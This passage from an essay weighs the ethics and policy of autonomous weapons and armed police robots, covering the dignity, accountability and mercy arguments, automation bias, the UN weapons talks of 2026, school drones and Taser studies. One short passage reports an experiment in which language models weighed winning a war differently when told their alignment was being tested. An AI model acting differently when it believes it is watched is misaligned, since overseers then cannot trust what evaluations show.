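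Average accuracy also doesn't show whether mistakes happen together. Ten officers make their mistakes on different days and for different reasons. Robots running the same program might make no mistakes for years, then all fire on children with umbrellas on the same morning because of a faulty update.

Arkin did not claim that existing machines had reached the third step, and he has supported a moratorium until they meet a proper standard. The imaginary robot is assumed to have reached the third step, so only the fourth remains to be examined. The other philosophers in this debate deny that the number of wrongful deaths determines who, or what, should shoot.

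### Whether a calculation can respect the person it kills

Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, asked states in 2013 to suspend work on weapons that choose their own human targets. He argued that human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object. Anyone who means to kill a person must therefore consider him as a human being and be able to decide not to kill him. A machine only compares sensor readings with a rule, so on this view a killing by a machine wrongs the victim, even if a conscientious officer would have shot him too.

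Asaro reached a similar conclusion in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) by comparing the decision to kill with a trial. Even if software convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, a defendant could still insist that human beings weigh the evidence and hear his side. Killing is at least as serious as a conviction, so it should require human judgement too. The comparison is weaker for a school shooting than for a planned military strike, because a police officer with one second to act has no time to hear the gunman's side.

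Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, objected in 2016 that the dignity argument also applies to conventional weapons. An artillery gunner who knows only a map reference can't consider the individual people the shell will hit, and it makes no difference to them whether a person or a program aimed it. Birnbacher accepts that weapons can violate dignity, for example by terrorising a population, but he doesn't think autonomous weapons do so more than comparable conventional ones.

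Heyns's defenders can answer that the gunner decides to fire at that place on that day, while the last human decision behind a robot's shot may be months old and not about any particular person. This difference is real but one of degree, since a commander who launches an autonomous weapon at a particular column of tanks decides about as much as the gunner. Dignity is therefore a better reason to keep human decisions recent and specific than to avoid software altogether.

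The accurate robot is a hard case for Heyns. A harmless pupil carrying a tripod would have good reason to prefer meeting the robot, which is one-fifth as likely to kill him as an officer is. Heyns could reply that people sometimes accept an indignity to reduce their risk of death, but it is still an indignity. That seems right, but it makes dignity one consideration among others, and dignity would have to matter a great deal to justify eight deaths.

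The dignity argument is weaker when a real gunman can surrender to the robot. In the airliner case, the German judges found that shooting down a plane carrying only attackers would not violate their dignity, because they could give up. A robot that warns a gunman, watches his response and accepts his surrender also leaves the outcome partly to him. The argument is much stronger against a weapon that circles over a battlefield and attacks anything shaped like a person, because its targets cannot change the outcome by surrendering.

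### Who answers for the death

In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow assumes that killing in war is acceptable only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths. He argues that it would be unfair to blame a programmer who warned the army that the machine would make choices he could not foresee, or a commander who had no control over which target it chose. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because nothing done to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concludes that if nobody can fairly be held responsible, armies should not use the weapon. He compares it to a child soldier, who can act beyond his commander's control but is too young to bear the blame.

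Critics mostly reject the claim about the commander. A police chief who deploys a robot knowing that it kills two harmless people per thousand encounters can hardly claim that those deaths were unforeseeable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016) that society assigns responsibility for other dangerous engineering in the same way. Regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, and if it fails more often than that, the builders or the regulators are at fault. If a well-built bridge collapses in a freak storm, perhaps nobody is to blame, but building bridges is still permissible. They judge such technologies by whether the remaining risk falls fairly on people.

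Sparrow could reply that the chief is responsible for taking the risk, but nobody is responsible for this particular death. That is also true of many shootings by human officers. When an officer reasonably mistakes a toy for a gun, the law excuses him and the family has nobody to blame. If Sparrow's premise requires a guilty person for every death, it rules out armed police as well as armed robots. A more plausible version requires only someone who must explain the death, compensate the family and prevent similar deaths. A legislature can appoint that person before the robot is put into use.

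The appointed person would need reliable evidence of what the robot did. The investigators at Zaporizhzhia had such evidence only because the drone's computer was unencrypted. A police robot would have to keep a record of its sensor readings and calculations that the police could not alter. If these conditions are met, the need to hold someone responsible is not a good reason to choose the officer who kills ten people over the robot that kills two. If anything, careful testing makes responsibility clearer, because the people who deploy the robot know more precisely what risk they are accepting.

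### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raise an objection that would hold however accurate the machine became. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), they argue that it is not enough that good reasons support a killing; the killer should also act for those reasons. A machine has no beliefs or desires, so it cannot act for any reason, even when it shoots the right person.

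They support this with the example of a racist who joins the army in a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he hates. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets, but most people would be uneasy about sending him. A robot, unlike the racist, has no evil motives, so they also consider a sociopath who hates nobody but is completely unmoved by the harm he does. Many people would be uneasy about sending him too, and he seems closer to the robot.

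But part of that unease comes from the suspicion that such a man will eventually break the rules, and readers of the example are supposed to ignore this. Police dogs and guided missiles do not understand the reasons for an attack either, but the people who send them do. If a city council adopts a firing rule to protect pupils, a robot that shoots under that rule is carrying out a decision made for a good reason. Purves and his colleagues can answer that the council never thought about the particular man the robot kills, so nobody had a reason for killing *him*. This is close to Heyns's complaint, and a recent, specific human decision would again largely meet it.

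A language model can give moral reasons for what it recommends, but this does not show that it acts on them. In Chupilkin's experiment, telling the models that their alignment was being tested changed how much weight they gave to winning a war.

Suppose a decent soldier would wrongly kill ten people on a mission, while a sociopath, who is more careful, would wrongly kill only two. Many people would still find something missing in the sociopath's conduct. But if a commander sent the decent soldier for that reason, it would be hard to explain the choice to the families of the eight additional people killed.

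### Mercy

In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a chance to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted that he was a poor shot, but wrote that he held fire partly because the trousers made the man look like a fellow human being rather than an enemy.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, tells a similar story in *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 a girl of about five or six, herding goats, circled his team on a mountainside in Afghanistan. The soldiers worked out that she was reporting their position to enemy fighters by radio. Scharre thinks the law of war would have allowed them to shoot her, because she was taking part in hostilities. Nobody on the team suggested it. He argues a robot programmed only to follow the law would have killed her.

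The argument from mercy is that the rules of war permit more killing than decent people are willing to do. Soldiers sometimes spare people they could lawfully kill, and this is one of the few good things about how wars are fought. A machine that attacks whenever its rule allows would never show this restraint. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had something like this in mind when he called autonomous weapons "merciless" in November 2026 (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

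A designer could program some mercy by forbidding attacks on children or by requiring a wide margin above the firing threshold. Such rules would save the girl in Scharre's account. Orwell spared an enemy soldier because the man was holding up his trousers as he ran, and nobody writing rules of engagement would anticipate that. But the freedom that lets a soldier show mercy also lets him be cruel, and people tend to spare those who remind them of themselves. An army that replaced its soldiers with law-abiding machines would lose both the mercy and the massacres, and whether that is an improvement depends on how its soldiers behave.

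Accuracy does not answer this argument, because killing the girl would not have been a mistake under the robot's rule. The figure of eight lives covers harmless people shot in error, while mercy protects people whom the rule correctly identifies as targets. The argument matters much less in policing, where force is lawful only if it is necessary. The law already requires the police to spare the gunman if they can do so without endangering the pupils. If they can't, sparing him leaves the pupils in danger.

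### A person who approves each shot

Requiring a person to approve each shot seems to meet all of these objections, but only if that person really makes the decision. An approver who does can consider the target as a human being, act for a reason, refuse out of mercy and answer for the result. But people who work with reliable machines tend to stop checking them, which psychologists call automation bias.

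Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether automated advice biases people's decisions in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored the instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The computer was usually right but failed to report six events. Students with the computer noticed only about 59 per cent of those events, compared with about 97 per cent for students without it. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although their instruments showed that it was wrong. Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but the same researchers found similar errors among professional pilots.

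Knowing a little about AI may lead people to rely on it too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a computer or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off as knowledge increased. A short training course might therefore make a sceptical officer too trusting of AI.

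The best-known military example is Lavender, a program that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published interviews about it with anonymous intelligence officers. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the officers knew that the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they had little time because their superiors wanted more targets, not because a missile was incoming.

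In the corridor, the time may really be short. The earlier rule for when to wait can be adapted to show when approval is worth the delay. Let c be the share of mistaken shots that the approver would stop, and assume that he never blocks a justified one. As before, d is the number of extra deaths to expect from the delay if the man is an attacker. Approval is worth having if

p × d < c × w × (1 − p) × (k + b)

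At p = 0.95 and a weight of ten, an approver who stops 80 per cent of the mistakes justifies a delay that loses up to 0.36 lives. One who stops only 10 per cent justifies a loss of no more than 0.045. The gunman at Antioch High School killed one student in 17 seconds. At that rate, a five-second check would lose about 0.3 lives, so it would be justified with the first approver but not with the second.

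As the robot becomes more reliable, a human check can add less, and a bored human is likely to do it less carefully. At an accuracy of p = 0.99, even the careful approver's check justifies a delay of little more than one second at the Antioch rate.

But these figures assume that the man is already shooting. If he is only standing there with a long object, a five-second delay will usually do little harm, and the picture is also more likely to be misleading. A city that allowed such a robot at all would therefore do best to require approval whenever nobody has fired yet. Such a check would have worked at Kenwood High School.

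The police could also measure c by sending approvers known false alarms, mixed in with real cases, and counting how many they stop. They could show approvers the picture before the software's assessment, so that approvers have to form their own opinion first. Without such measures, the approver may serve mainly to take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

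### Instructions written in advance

If there is no time for approval, a person could make the decision earlier. S. Kate Devitt proposed this in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), using advance care directives as a model. In such a directive, a patient writes down which treatments doctors may give if he can no longer speak for himself. Devitt suggests that a commander could think through a future situation and sign binding instructions for an autonomous weapon before launching it. The commander would then be responsible for what the weapon did within those instructions, even if it acted too fast for anyone to follow.

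After hearing reports of gunfire, a police commander might sign an instruction letting the school robot fire only inside the school building, only at a person it has seen shoot at someone, and only for the next twenty minutes. This would be far more specific than a firing threshold chosen a year earlier. It would also answer much of Sparrow's objection, because a named person would have decided to accept a particular risk on a particular day.

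The medical comparison fails on consent. Unlike a patient, whose directive covers his own body, the commander gives a directive that affects strangers who have not agreed to it. The patient's directive is a good model for how someone can be responsible in advance, but it does not show that anyone has the right to make this decision for other people.

Advance instructions also work badly when something unexpected happens. A doctor can interpret a patient's wishes sensibly, but a robot will apply the instruction as written. If a plain-clothes officer had just shot the attacker, the instruction above would allow the robot to kill the officer. Short time limits and small areas reduce the number of surprises but can't remove them, and the author can exempt only people they thought of. Advance instructions are therefore a reasonable addition to human approval for the seconds when approval would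 come too late, but a poor replacement for it when someone has time to assess the situation.

### What states have accepted

Governments have discussed these questions for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

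The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", according to its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning such mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons that target people would not seriously endanger civilians, the wounded and soldiers trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces would start using them, and that governments or armed groups would modify or misuse them.

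A sufficiently accurate machine would remove the danger to the wounded and the surrendering, but the concern about misuse would remain because a government could still change the target from enemy riflemen to protesters. Guterres and the ICRC's president raised an objection that does not depend on accuracy in their joint appeal of August 2026, calling the targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line", according to Al-Monitor (2026).

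The proposal would limit targets to objects that are military by nature. This would also protect an ordinary bus that had carried troops, because it might be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon struck.

An expert group of the member states, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, held 30 days of formal meetings over three years on the possible contents of an agreement. He told diplomats the following week that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, though the meeting ran into the early hours of 5 September. The report describes what an autonomous weapon is, requires "control and human judgement", and covers testing, risk reduction and accountability. It is not a treaty and does not bind anyone.

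The definition is fairly broad. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explains that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. A weapon meets the definition if the people planning the attack give it only a category of target and it chooses which members to attack, but not if they have already picked out a specific group, such as a particular enemy formation. This is close to the distinction that mattered in the dignity argument, between a decision about particular targets and one about nobody in particular.

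The report is much weaker on what human control requires. During the last week, Human Rights Watch urged states to add the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". It also wanted to keep draft provisions that only a human could change a weapon's targets and mission, and that someone could always deactivate it. Türkiye said on the final evening that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct human control, and that a weapon could act by itself within limits a person had authorised beforehand. Devitt's advance instructions would satisfy that reading, but much looser instructions might too.

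Other provisions were cut. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the day before the report was adopted, the chair explains why he removed one paragraph. Some states would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing duties. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version dropped references to ethical considerations and to whether a weapon's behaviour is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. That last omission matters for Sparrow's problem because nobody can answer for a machine's decision without being able to reconstruct it.

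The following week, two months after the attack at Zaporizhzhia, Russia told the meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce the harm done in war. This is Arkin's argument without his condition that the machines first be proven.

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and nine states, including China, abstained, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. Some newspapers attributed the vote to the UN General Assembly, but the ICRC says it took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The full Assembly had passed a resolution on the same subject in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according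 to its official record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Support was therefore broad but not growing. Such resolutions do not bind the opponents, which include some of the countries most likely to build these weapons.

The member states of the weapons convention met in Geneva from 16 November for their five-yearly Review Conference. Campaigners wanted one year of negotiations on a binding treaty, while the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document. Around 100 countries supported regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", as its president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots'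 pact*.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Anews reports that the ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and repeated its call for a ban on weapons that target people. The mandate is still a modest advance on their previous one, which was only to formulate possible elements of an instrument. But any convention member that voted against the October resolution can block a binding treaty in 2028.

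Even a strict treaty might not cover the robot in the school corridor, because the convention deals with weapons in armed conflict. The September report also narrowed its scope from international law in general to the law of war. Limits on police robots will have to come from human rights law and from national and local legislatures.

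## Social benefits and costs of robots that may use force

A city council or state legislature that sets those limits has to consider not only whether a single shot is justified, but also how many lives armed robots could save and how police officers would behave once they had the robots. Almost all the evidence is American, and it comes from remote-controlled machines and older equipment such as the Taser, a handheld weapon that delivers an electric shock through barbed darts.

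### How many deaths robots could prevent

Attackers killed 64 American police officers in 2024, according to the FBI, and 258 from 2021 through 2024. Robots could have prevented only some of these deaths. Officers often die in ambushes or at traffic stops, where nobody would have had time to send a robot ahead of them. A robot is most likely to help when police know about the danger beforehand, as with a barricaded gunman.

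Police kill many more people than that. There is no complete official count, but Mapping Police Violence, a research group that compiles news reports and public records, put the American total for 2024 at more than 1,300. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings recorded an average of about a thousand a year from 2015 to 2024. More than half of those killed had a gun, about one in six had a knife, and about one in seventeen was unarmed.

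A robot that can wait before using force is most useful when police confront a man with a knife. He can kill an officer who stands a few metres away, so the officer may shoot when he steps forward. A robot can let him approach and even stab it while a negotiator talks to him through its loudspeaker. If he is alone in a room, waiting endangers nobody except him, but it helps much less if he is holding a hostage. Roughly 170 of the thousand police shootings each year involve knives, though many of those happen too fast for a robot to arrive.

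There is good evidence that patience reduces both force and injuries. *Assessing the Impact of De-escalation Training on Police Behavior* (Robin Engel and colleagues, 2022) evaluates a course in Louisville, Kentucky, that teaches officers to use distance, cover and time with agitated people who don't have guns. The police trained their divisions one after another, so the researchers could compare trained officers with those not yet trained. After training, uses of force fell by 28 per cent, injuries to civilians by 26 per cent and injuries to officers by 36 per cent. These results support the argument for waiting, but they also mean that a city can get part of the benefit without buying a robot.

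Unarmed drones don't seem to have reduced police use of force so far, though they should help in the same way, because they show officers what they are about to face. In February 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that drones shorten police response times, but they found no evidence that drones reduce police shootings or the use of force, according to World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper.

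Mass shootings are rarer, but speed matters more in them. The FBI counted 24 "active shooter" incidents in 2024, in which someone was killing or trying to kill people in a populated place. The gunmen killed 23 people and wounded 83. The FBI's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (Blair and Schweit, 2014) found that 44 of the 63 incidents whose duration it could establish ended within five minutes, including 23 that ended within two. Police often arrived too late, and in 21 of the 45 cases where they confronted the gunman, he killed or wounded at least one officer. A robot already in the building could reach the gunman sooner and take the first bullets.

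### The school drones of Mithril Defense

Mithril Defense, a Texas company, sells schools a system based on this idea, called Campus Guardian Angel. Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,700 students, was the first to install it. The drones weigh about two pounds (0.9 kilograms) and wait in boxes around the school. When a teacher presses a panic button, pilots in Austin, Texas, launch the nearest ones and steer them using the school's cameras and a digital map. The drones carry sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel, and can ram a person at up to 60 miles an hour, according to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026).

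Pilots control these robots remotely. If a student is walking down a corridor with a gun but has not fired, the pilots can use a two-way radio to try to talk him into putting it down. If he is already shooting people, they immediately ram him with a robot or spray him, as a company official explains in Geo News' *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026).

Mithril aims to launch a drone within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. These targets have not been tested in a real shooting. The shooting at Antioch High School lasted 17 seconds. If a teacher had pressed the alert button two seconds after the first shot, a drone that took 15 seconds to reach the gunman would have arrived as he stopped shooting.

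The drones might help more in longer attacks. The company's chief executive, Justin Marston, says that the 2022 massacre in Uvalde, Texas, inspired the project. A gunman killed 19 students and two teachers there, and police took 77 minutes to reach and kill him. But he spent nearly all of that time inside adjoining classrooms, and Police1 reports that Marston admitted the drones cannot break through doors or some kinds of window. They would have had to catch the gunman in the corridor, or an officer would have had to open a door.

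Marston also says the company will ask local police for permission to use force but will not wait for it in an emergency. That is reasonable while someone is shooting, when even a careful check may not be worth the delay. But if a student is only holding a long object, the pilot should ask first. The pilot, a company employee in another state, decides which situation he is in, so he could use force against a child on his own judgement. Before a school installs the system, the school's contract should define an emergency, preferably as a shot fired or an attack under way, and name the person who will be responsible for mistakes.

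A pilot in Austin is in no danger, so he could check again before acting, but a company's promise to stop an attacker within 60 seconds gives him a reason to hurry.

Mistakes could do serious harm. A two-pound drone at 60 miles an hour carries about 330 joules of energy, nearly three times as much as a baseball thrown at 90 miles an hour. A blow to the head at that speed could badly injure a child. The Spokesman-Review's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* reports that Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, worries that pilots might hit a fleeing student, or mistake a police officer for the gunman after a false alarm. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) says that a gunman who shoots at a small moving drone may hit the people running away behind it.

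Deputies in Deltona train with the drone pilots, which should make a drone less likely to strike one of them. But the public demonstrations have mostly involved dummies that stand still. A better test would use actors who run, hide and swap clothes, along with an armed plain-clothes officer. It would also include a few false alarms that the pilots did not know about. Independent observers could count how often the drones struck the wrong person.

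Florida plans a different evaluation, which will count violent incidents, measure response times and ask parents, students and staff whether they feel safer. This can show whether the system is popular, but it has almost no chance of showing whether it saves lives, because school shootings are so rare. The Washington Post has recorded 435 since 1999, or about 16 a year. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so an average school would have a shooting about once every 6,000 years, and nine schools with drones would together have one about every 700 years.

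Because school shootings are rare, the drones are expensive for each shooting they might stop. Georgia legislators set aside $550,000 for five schools, or $110,000 each, and Florida's first pilot cost $557,000 for three. School shootings have become more common, but even at three times the average yearly rate since 1999, drones in every school would cost about $230 million per shooting at Georgia's price. American transport regulators value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the drones would have to save about 17 lives per shooting to justify their cost. Most school shootings kill one person or nobody.

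Prices may fall, and a state could choose schools far from a police station. Bill King, a co-founder of Mithril, also hopes the drones will deter attackers. They might deter some, but many school gunmen expect to die. Jaclyn Corin, who survived the 2018 shooting in Parkland, Florida, told The Spokesman-Review that spending on responses to shootings takes money away from preventing them. Security consultants quoted by the newspaper think locking the outside doors works just as well. Florida has nevertheless approved another $564,000 for the following school year.

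### What happened when police received Tasers

A remote pilot who faces no risk and has a weapon that seldom kills may use force more often than an officer on the scene would. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, has opposed even less-lethal weapons on drones because they make force too easy to use. The corridor formula also tended to make force easier to use, since it allowed shocks on much weaker evidence than it required for shooting.

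The closest real precedent is the Taser, which was also meant to stop people from a distance without killing them. In the best-designed study of its effects, *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (2019), Barak Ariel and colleagues randomly varied whether an officer with a Taser worked on a given shift in the City of London. Over a year, officers on Taser shifts used force 48 per cent more often. They fired the Tasers only twice, so nearly all of the increase was in things like handcuffing and restraint. The researchers suggest that a visible weapon makes both officers and the people they deal with more aggressive. Assaults on officers also doubled, but only from three to six, which could easily be chance.

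The London trial shows that a weapon can change behaviour even if officers hardly use it. The effect may be smaller elsewhere, because most British officers carry no gun and the City of London is a small financial district. American officers already have guns, so people there hoped Tasers would replace some shootings.

In *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018), Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger studied what happened after Chicago gave Tasers to ordinary patrol officers in 2010. Taser use rose sharply, and at first officers mostly used Tasers in addition to other kinds of force. After retraining, they more often used them in place of other force. Fewer officers were injured, but injuries to civilians did not change, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that police fired their guns less.

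In *The Effect of Less-Lethal Weapons on Injuries in Police Use-of-Force Events* (2009), John MacDonald, Robert Kaminski and Michael Smith found that after police adopted Tasers, injuries to suspects fell by about half in Orlando and by 30 per cent in Austin. Officers used shocks on people they would otherwise have wrestled or clubbed, and shocks usually leave smaller wounds.

Deaths may have followed a different pattern. In *Relation of Taser Deployment to Increase in In-Custody Sudden Deaths*, Byron Lee and colleagues (2009) examined records from 50 Californian cities. In the first full year with Tasers, the rate of sudden deaths in custody was about six times the average of the previous five years, and the rate of deaths from police gunfire was more than double its earlier average. Both rates then fell back. The study did not compare these cities with cities without Tasers, so something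 else may have contributed, but early overuse of Tasers would explain the pattern and fit the retraining in Chicago.

These studies give stronger support to the worry that force will become more frequent than to the hope that shootings will fall. They also show that using force more often can be worthwhile if each use does less harm. If police used force 48 per cent more often, injuries per use would have to fall by about a third to keep total injuries the same. A robot might achieve a larger reduction if its operators really did wait. But a city that counted only the shootings it avoided would miss the additional people who were sprayed, shocked or rammed.

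### What happened when police received military equipment

Since the 1990s the Pentagon has given American police surplus equipment, from office furniture to rifles and armoured vehicles. Casey Delehanty and colleagues compared counties in four states in *Militarization and Police Violence* (2017). The expected number of killings by police in a year was 0.29 in a county that received no equipment and 0.66 in one that received the largest amount. The equipment may not explain the whole difference, since police who expect violence have more reason to ask for armoured vehicles.

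Two economic studies found that federal transfers of military equipment to local police reduced crime, and one also found fewer assaults on officers, but later research has cast doubt on these benefits. *Counterevidence of Crime-Reduction Effects from Federal Grants of Military Equipment to Local Police* (2021), by Anna Gunderson and colleagues, found serious errors in the earlier data, and the reduction in crime disappeared once they were corrected. *Police Demilitarization and Violent Crime* (2021), by Kenneth Lowande, studied the effects of a 2015 order by President Obama that made police return certain items, and found that violent crime and officer safety hardly changed afterwards.

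It is uncertain how much military equipment makes police more violent, and there is little evidence that it makes anyone safer. An armoured vehicle is a weaker precedent for a robot than a Taser is, because the vehicle itself doesn't apply force. Like a robot, though, it protects the people who use it.

How police use such protection matters more than the equipment itself. American police created SWAT teams, heavily armed special units, for emergencies such as hostage-taking. In *Militarization Fails to Enhance Police Safety or Reduce Crime but May Harm Police Reputation* (2018), Jonathan Mummolo studied every SWAT deployment in Maryland over several years and found that about nine in ten were to carry out search warrants. A police department that bought a robot for sieges could likewise come to use it for warrant searches, because sending it would seem sensible each time as a way to protect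 the officers at the door.

### Who would live with armed robots

Mummolo also found that SWAT teams went more often to areas with more Black residents, even after he accounted for local crime. Police would probably send armed robots to the same places. The robots' errors would then fall on people who already face more risk, since the Post's database shows police killing Black Americans at more than twice the rate of white Americans. Supporters could answer that those districts also have the most to gain if robots replace frightened officers. That could be true, but only if the robots replaced armed officers rather than joining them, and Chicago's experience with Tasers gives reason to doubt that they would.

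Armed robots may reduce trust in the police even if they never fire. In survey experiments, Mummolo showed people news reports with pictures of police in either ordinary or military gear. Those who saw the military gear were less willing to support police funding and patrols. People who distrust the police call them less often and share less information with them, and police need those calls and that information to find an attacker before he reaches a school.

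Robots that use force could reduce trust in robots used for negotiation. Police already use unarmed robots to carry a telephone to a barricaded man, so the two sides can talk without an officer having to approach him. After the Dallas bombing, such a man has some reason to fear what the robot is carrying. If robots regularly used force, he would have much more reason, and he might shoot at the robot or refuse the phone. A police department that wants to keep using robots this way should paint its negotiating robots differently from armed ones and never arm them.

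Officers might also get worse at talking to armed people if they practised it less. No study seems to have tested this in policing, but there is some evidence of a similar effect in medicine. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found growths in 22.4 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before its introduction. The study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. Still, police could need the skill at any time, for example when a robot's battery dies.

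### Faulty updates and hijacked robots

One faulty update could make every robot that installs it fail at once. In July 2024, a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Robots that switched off after a bad update would be a nuisance, but robots that used the wrong floor plan or misjudged their own speed could hurt people in many schools before anyone connected the accidents. Manufacturers can limit the damage by installing each update on a few machines first.

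Attackers can exploit the same uniformity. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection of several robots made by Unitree, a Chinese company. The flaw gave an attacker complete control of a robot, and one infected robot could infect others within range. A hacker who takes over a robot dog can use it to spy on people or knock them over, or to shoot them if it is armed.

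Police departments are acquiring drones that could later be armed. By February 2026, more than 1,000 American agencies, most of them police, had federal permission to fly drones beyond the operator's sight, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. The drones carry cameras, and software does much of the flying.

### Robots at protests

Governments have already used drones against demonstrators. In 2018 Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones on Palestinians protesting at the Gaza border fence. The ACLU of Massachusetts reports that a South African manufacturer has advertised a drone armed with plastic munitions to mining companies facing strikes. In the United States the known cases involve only surveillance. Predator drones monitored protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles in 2025, and a congressman responded with a bill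 to ban such flights, according to DefenseScoop (2025).

Supporters of armed police drones usually describe hostage-takers and school gunmen, and most of them would probably object to gassing a peaceful crowd. But a police chief who has a gas-carrying drone could use it on such a crowd just by deciding that the crowd is dangerous. When police officers face a protest in person, people can talk to them, and officers sometimes refuse to attack. Remote control keeps some of that restraint, because every drone needs a pilot who could refuse. With autonomous machines, one commander could disperse a crowd without needing anyone else to agree. That is a strong reason to forbid them in crowd control, even if they became very accurate.

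### What cities and manufacturers have tried

San Francisco's short-lived 2022 policy tried to restrict lethal robots to extreme cases, and its defenders could point to the Dallas bombing as an example. The EFF (2022) objected to the wording because police would decide what counted as a "critical" or "exigent" situation and might bring an armed robot to a protest. Oakland had dropped a similar plan a month earlier, within a week of a public outcry. San Francisco's eventual ban is clearer, but it covers only deadly force, so a robot with pepper gel or a Taser would still be allowed. Even this narrow ban could force officers to go in themselves if a situation like the one in Dallas occurred again. However, American police have not used a robot to kill since 2016, so the ban has done little harm so far.

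A draft police manual on the New Orleans police department's website in June 2026 allowed weapons on drones with the superintendent's written approval. The version in force since 1 July forbids weapons and hazardous materials of any kind. *New Orleans Cops Published Policy Document Allowing Weaponized Drones* (Gault, 2026) reports that the department said the earlier text was only a draft and that it will not arm its drones. The department did not explain how the draft came to be published.

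An approval rule like the one in the draft has some merit because it makes one official answerable for the decision. But that official, the superintendent, runs the department that wants the weapon, and the public might learn of the approval only after someone was hurt. The July rule is better on both counts, although the police can rewrite their own manual. The city council has since required quarterly public reports on drone flights, according to *New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands* (2026). These reports would be more useful if they also covered every threat or use of force, because a city could then see whether robots were replacing force by officers or adding to it.

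A 2018 federal statute forbids flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon, and Guariglia told Gault that he could not see how arming police drones would be legal. However, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise exceptions, and it does not regulate flights inside buildings such as schools. A Senate bill would have the FAA run a trial of police drones carrying non-lethal devices for use in active shootings and hostage-takings. Its sponsor argues that they would protect officers without deadly force (Office of Senator Jim Justice, 2026).

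Manufacturers' promises have not lasted as well as laws. Skydio, which supplies drones to New Orleans, wrote in 2020 that "we will not put weapons on our drones". When its chief executive, Adam Bry, backed away from that promise in June 2026, he argued that the people risking their lives should decide how to use its products. His argument is somewhat persuasive for soldiers, since elected governments are supposed to control armies. It is weaker for police drones, because the people the drones might hurt also have their lives at risk and have no say in the sale.

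Axon, which makes the Taser, halted work on a Taser-carrying drone for schools in 2022 after most of its ethics board resigned. A company can stop a product faster than any legislature could, but Mithril began selling a different school drone within a few years. In October 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots. Such a pledge binds at most the companies that sign it, and it doesn't stop buyers from adding weapons later. In 2024 the Chinese army displayed what appeared to be a Unitree robot dog with a rifle on its back. Unitree said it did not sell to the military.

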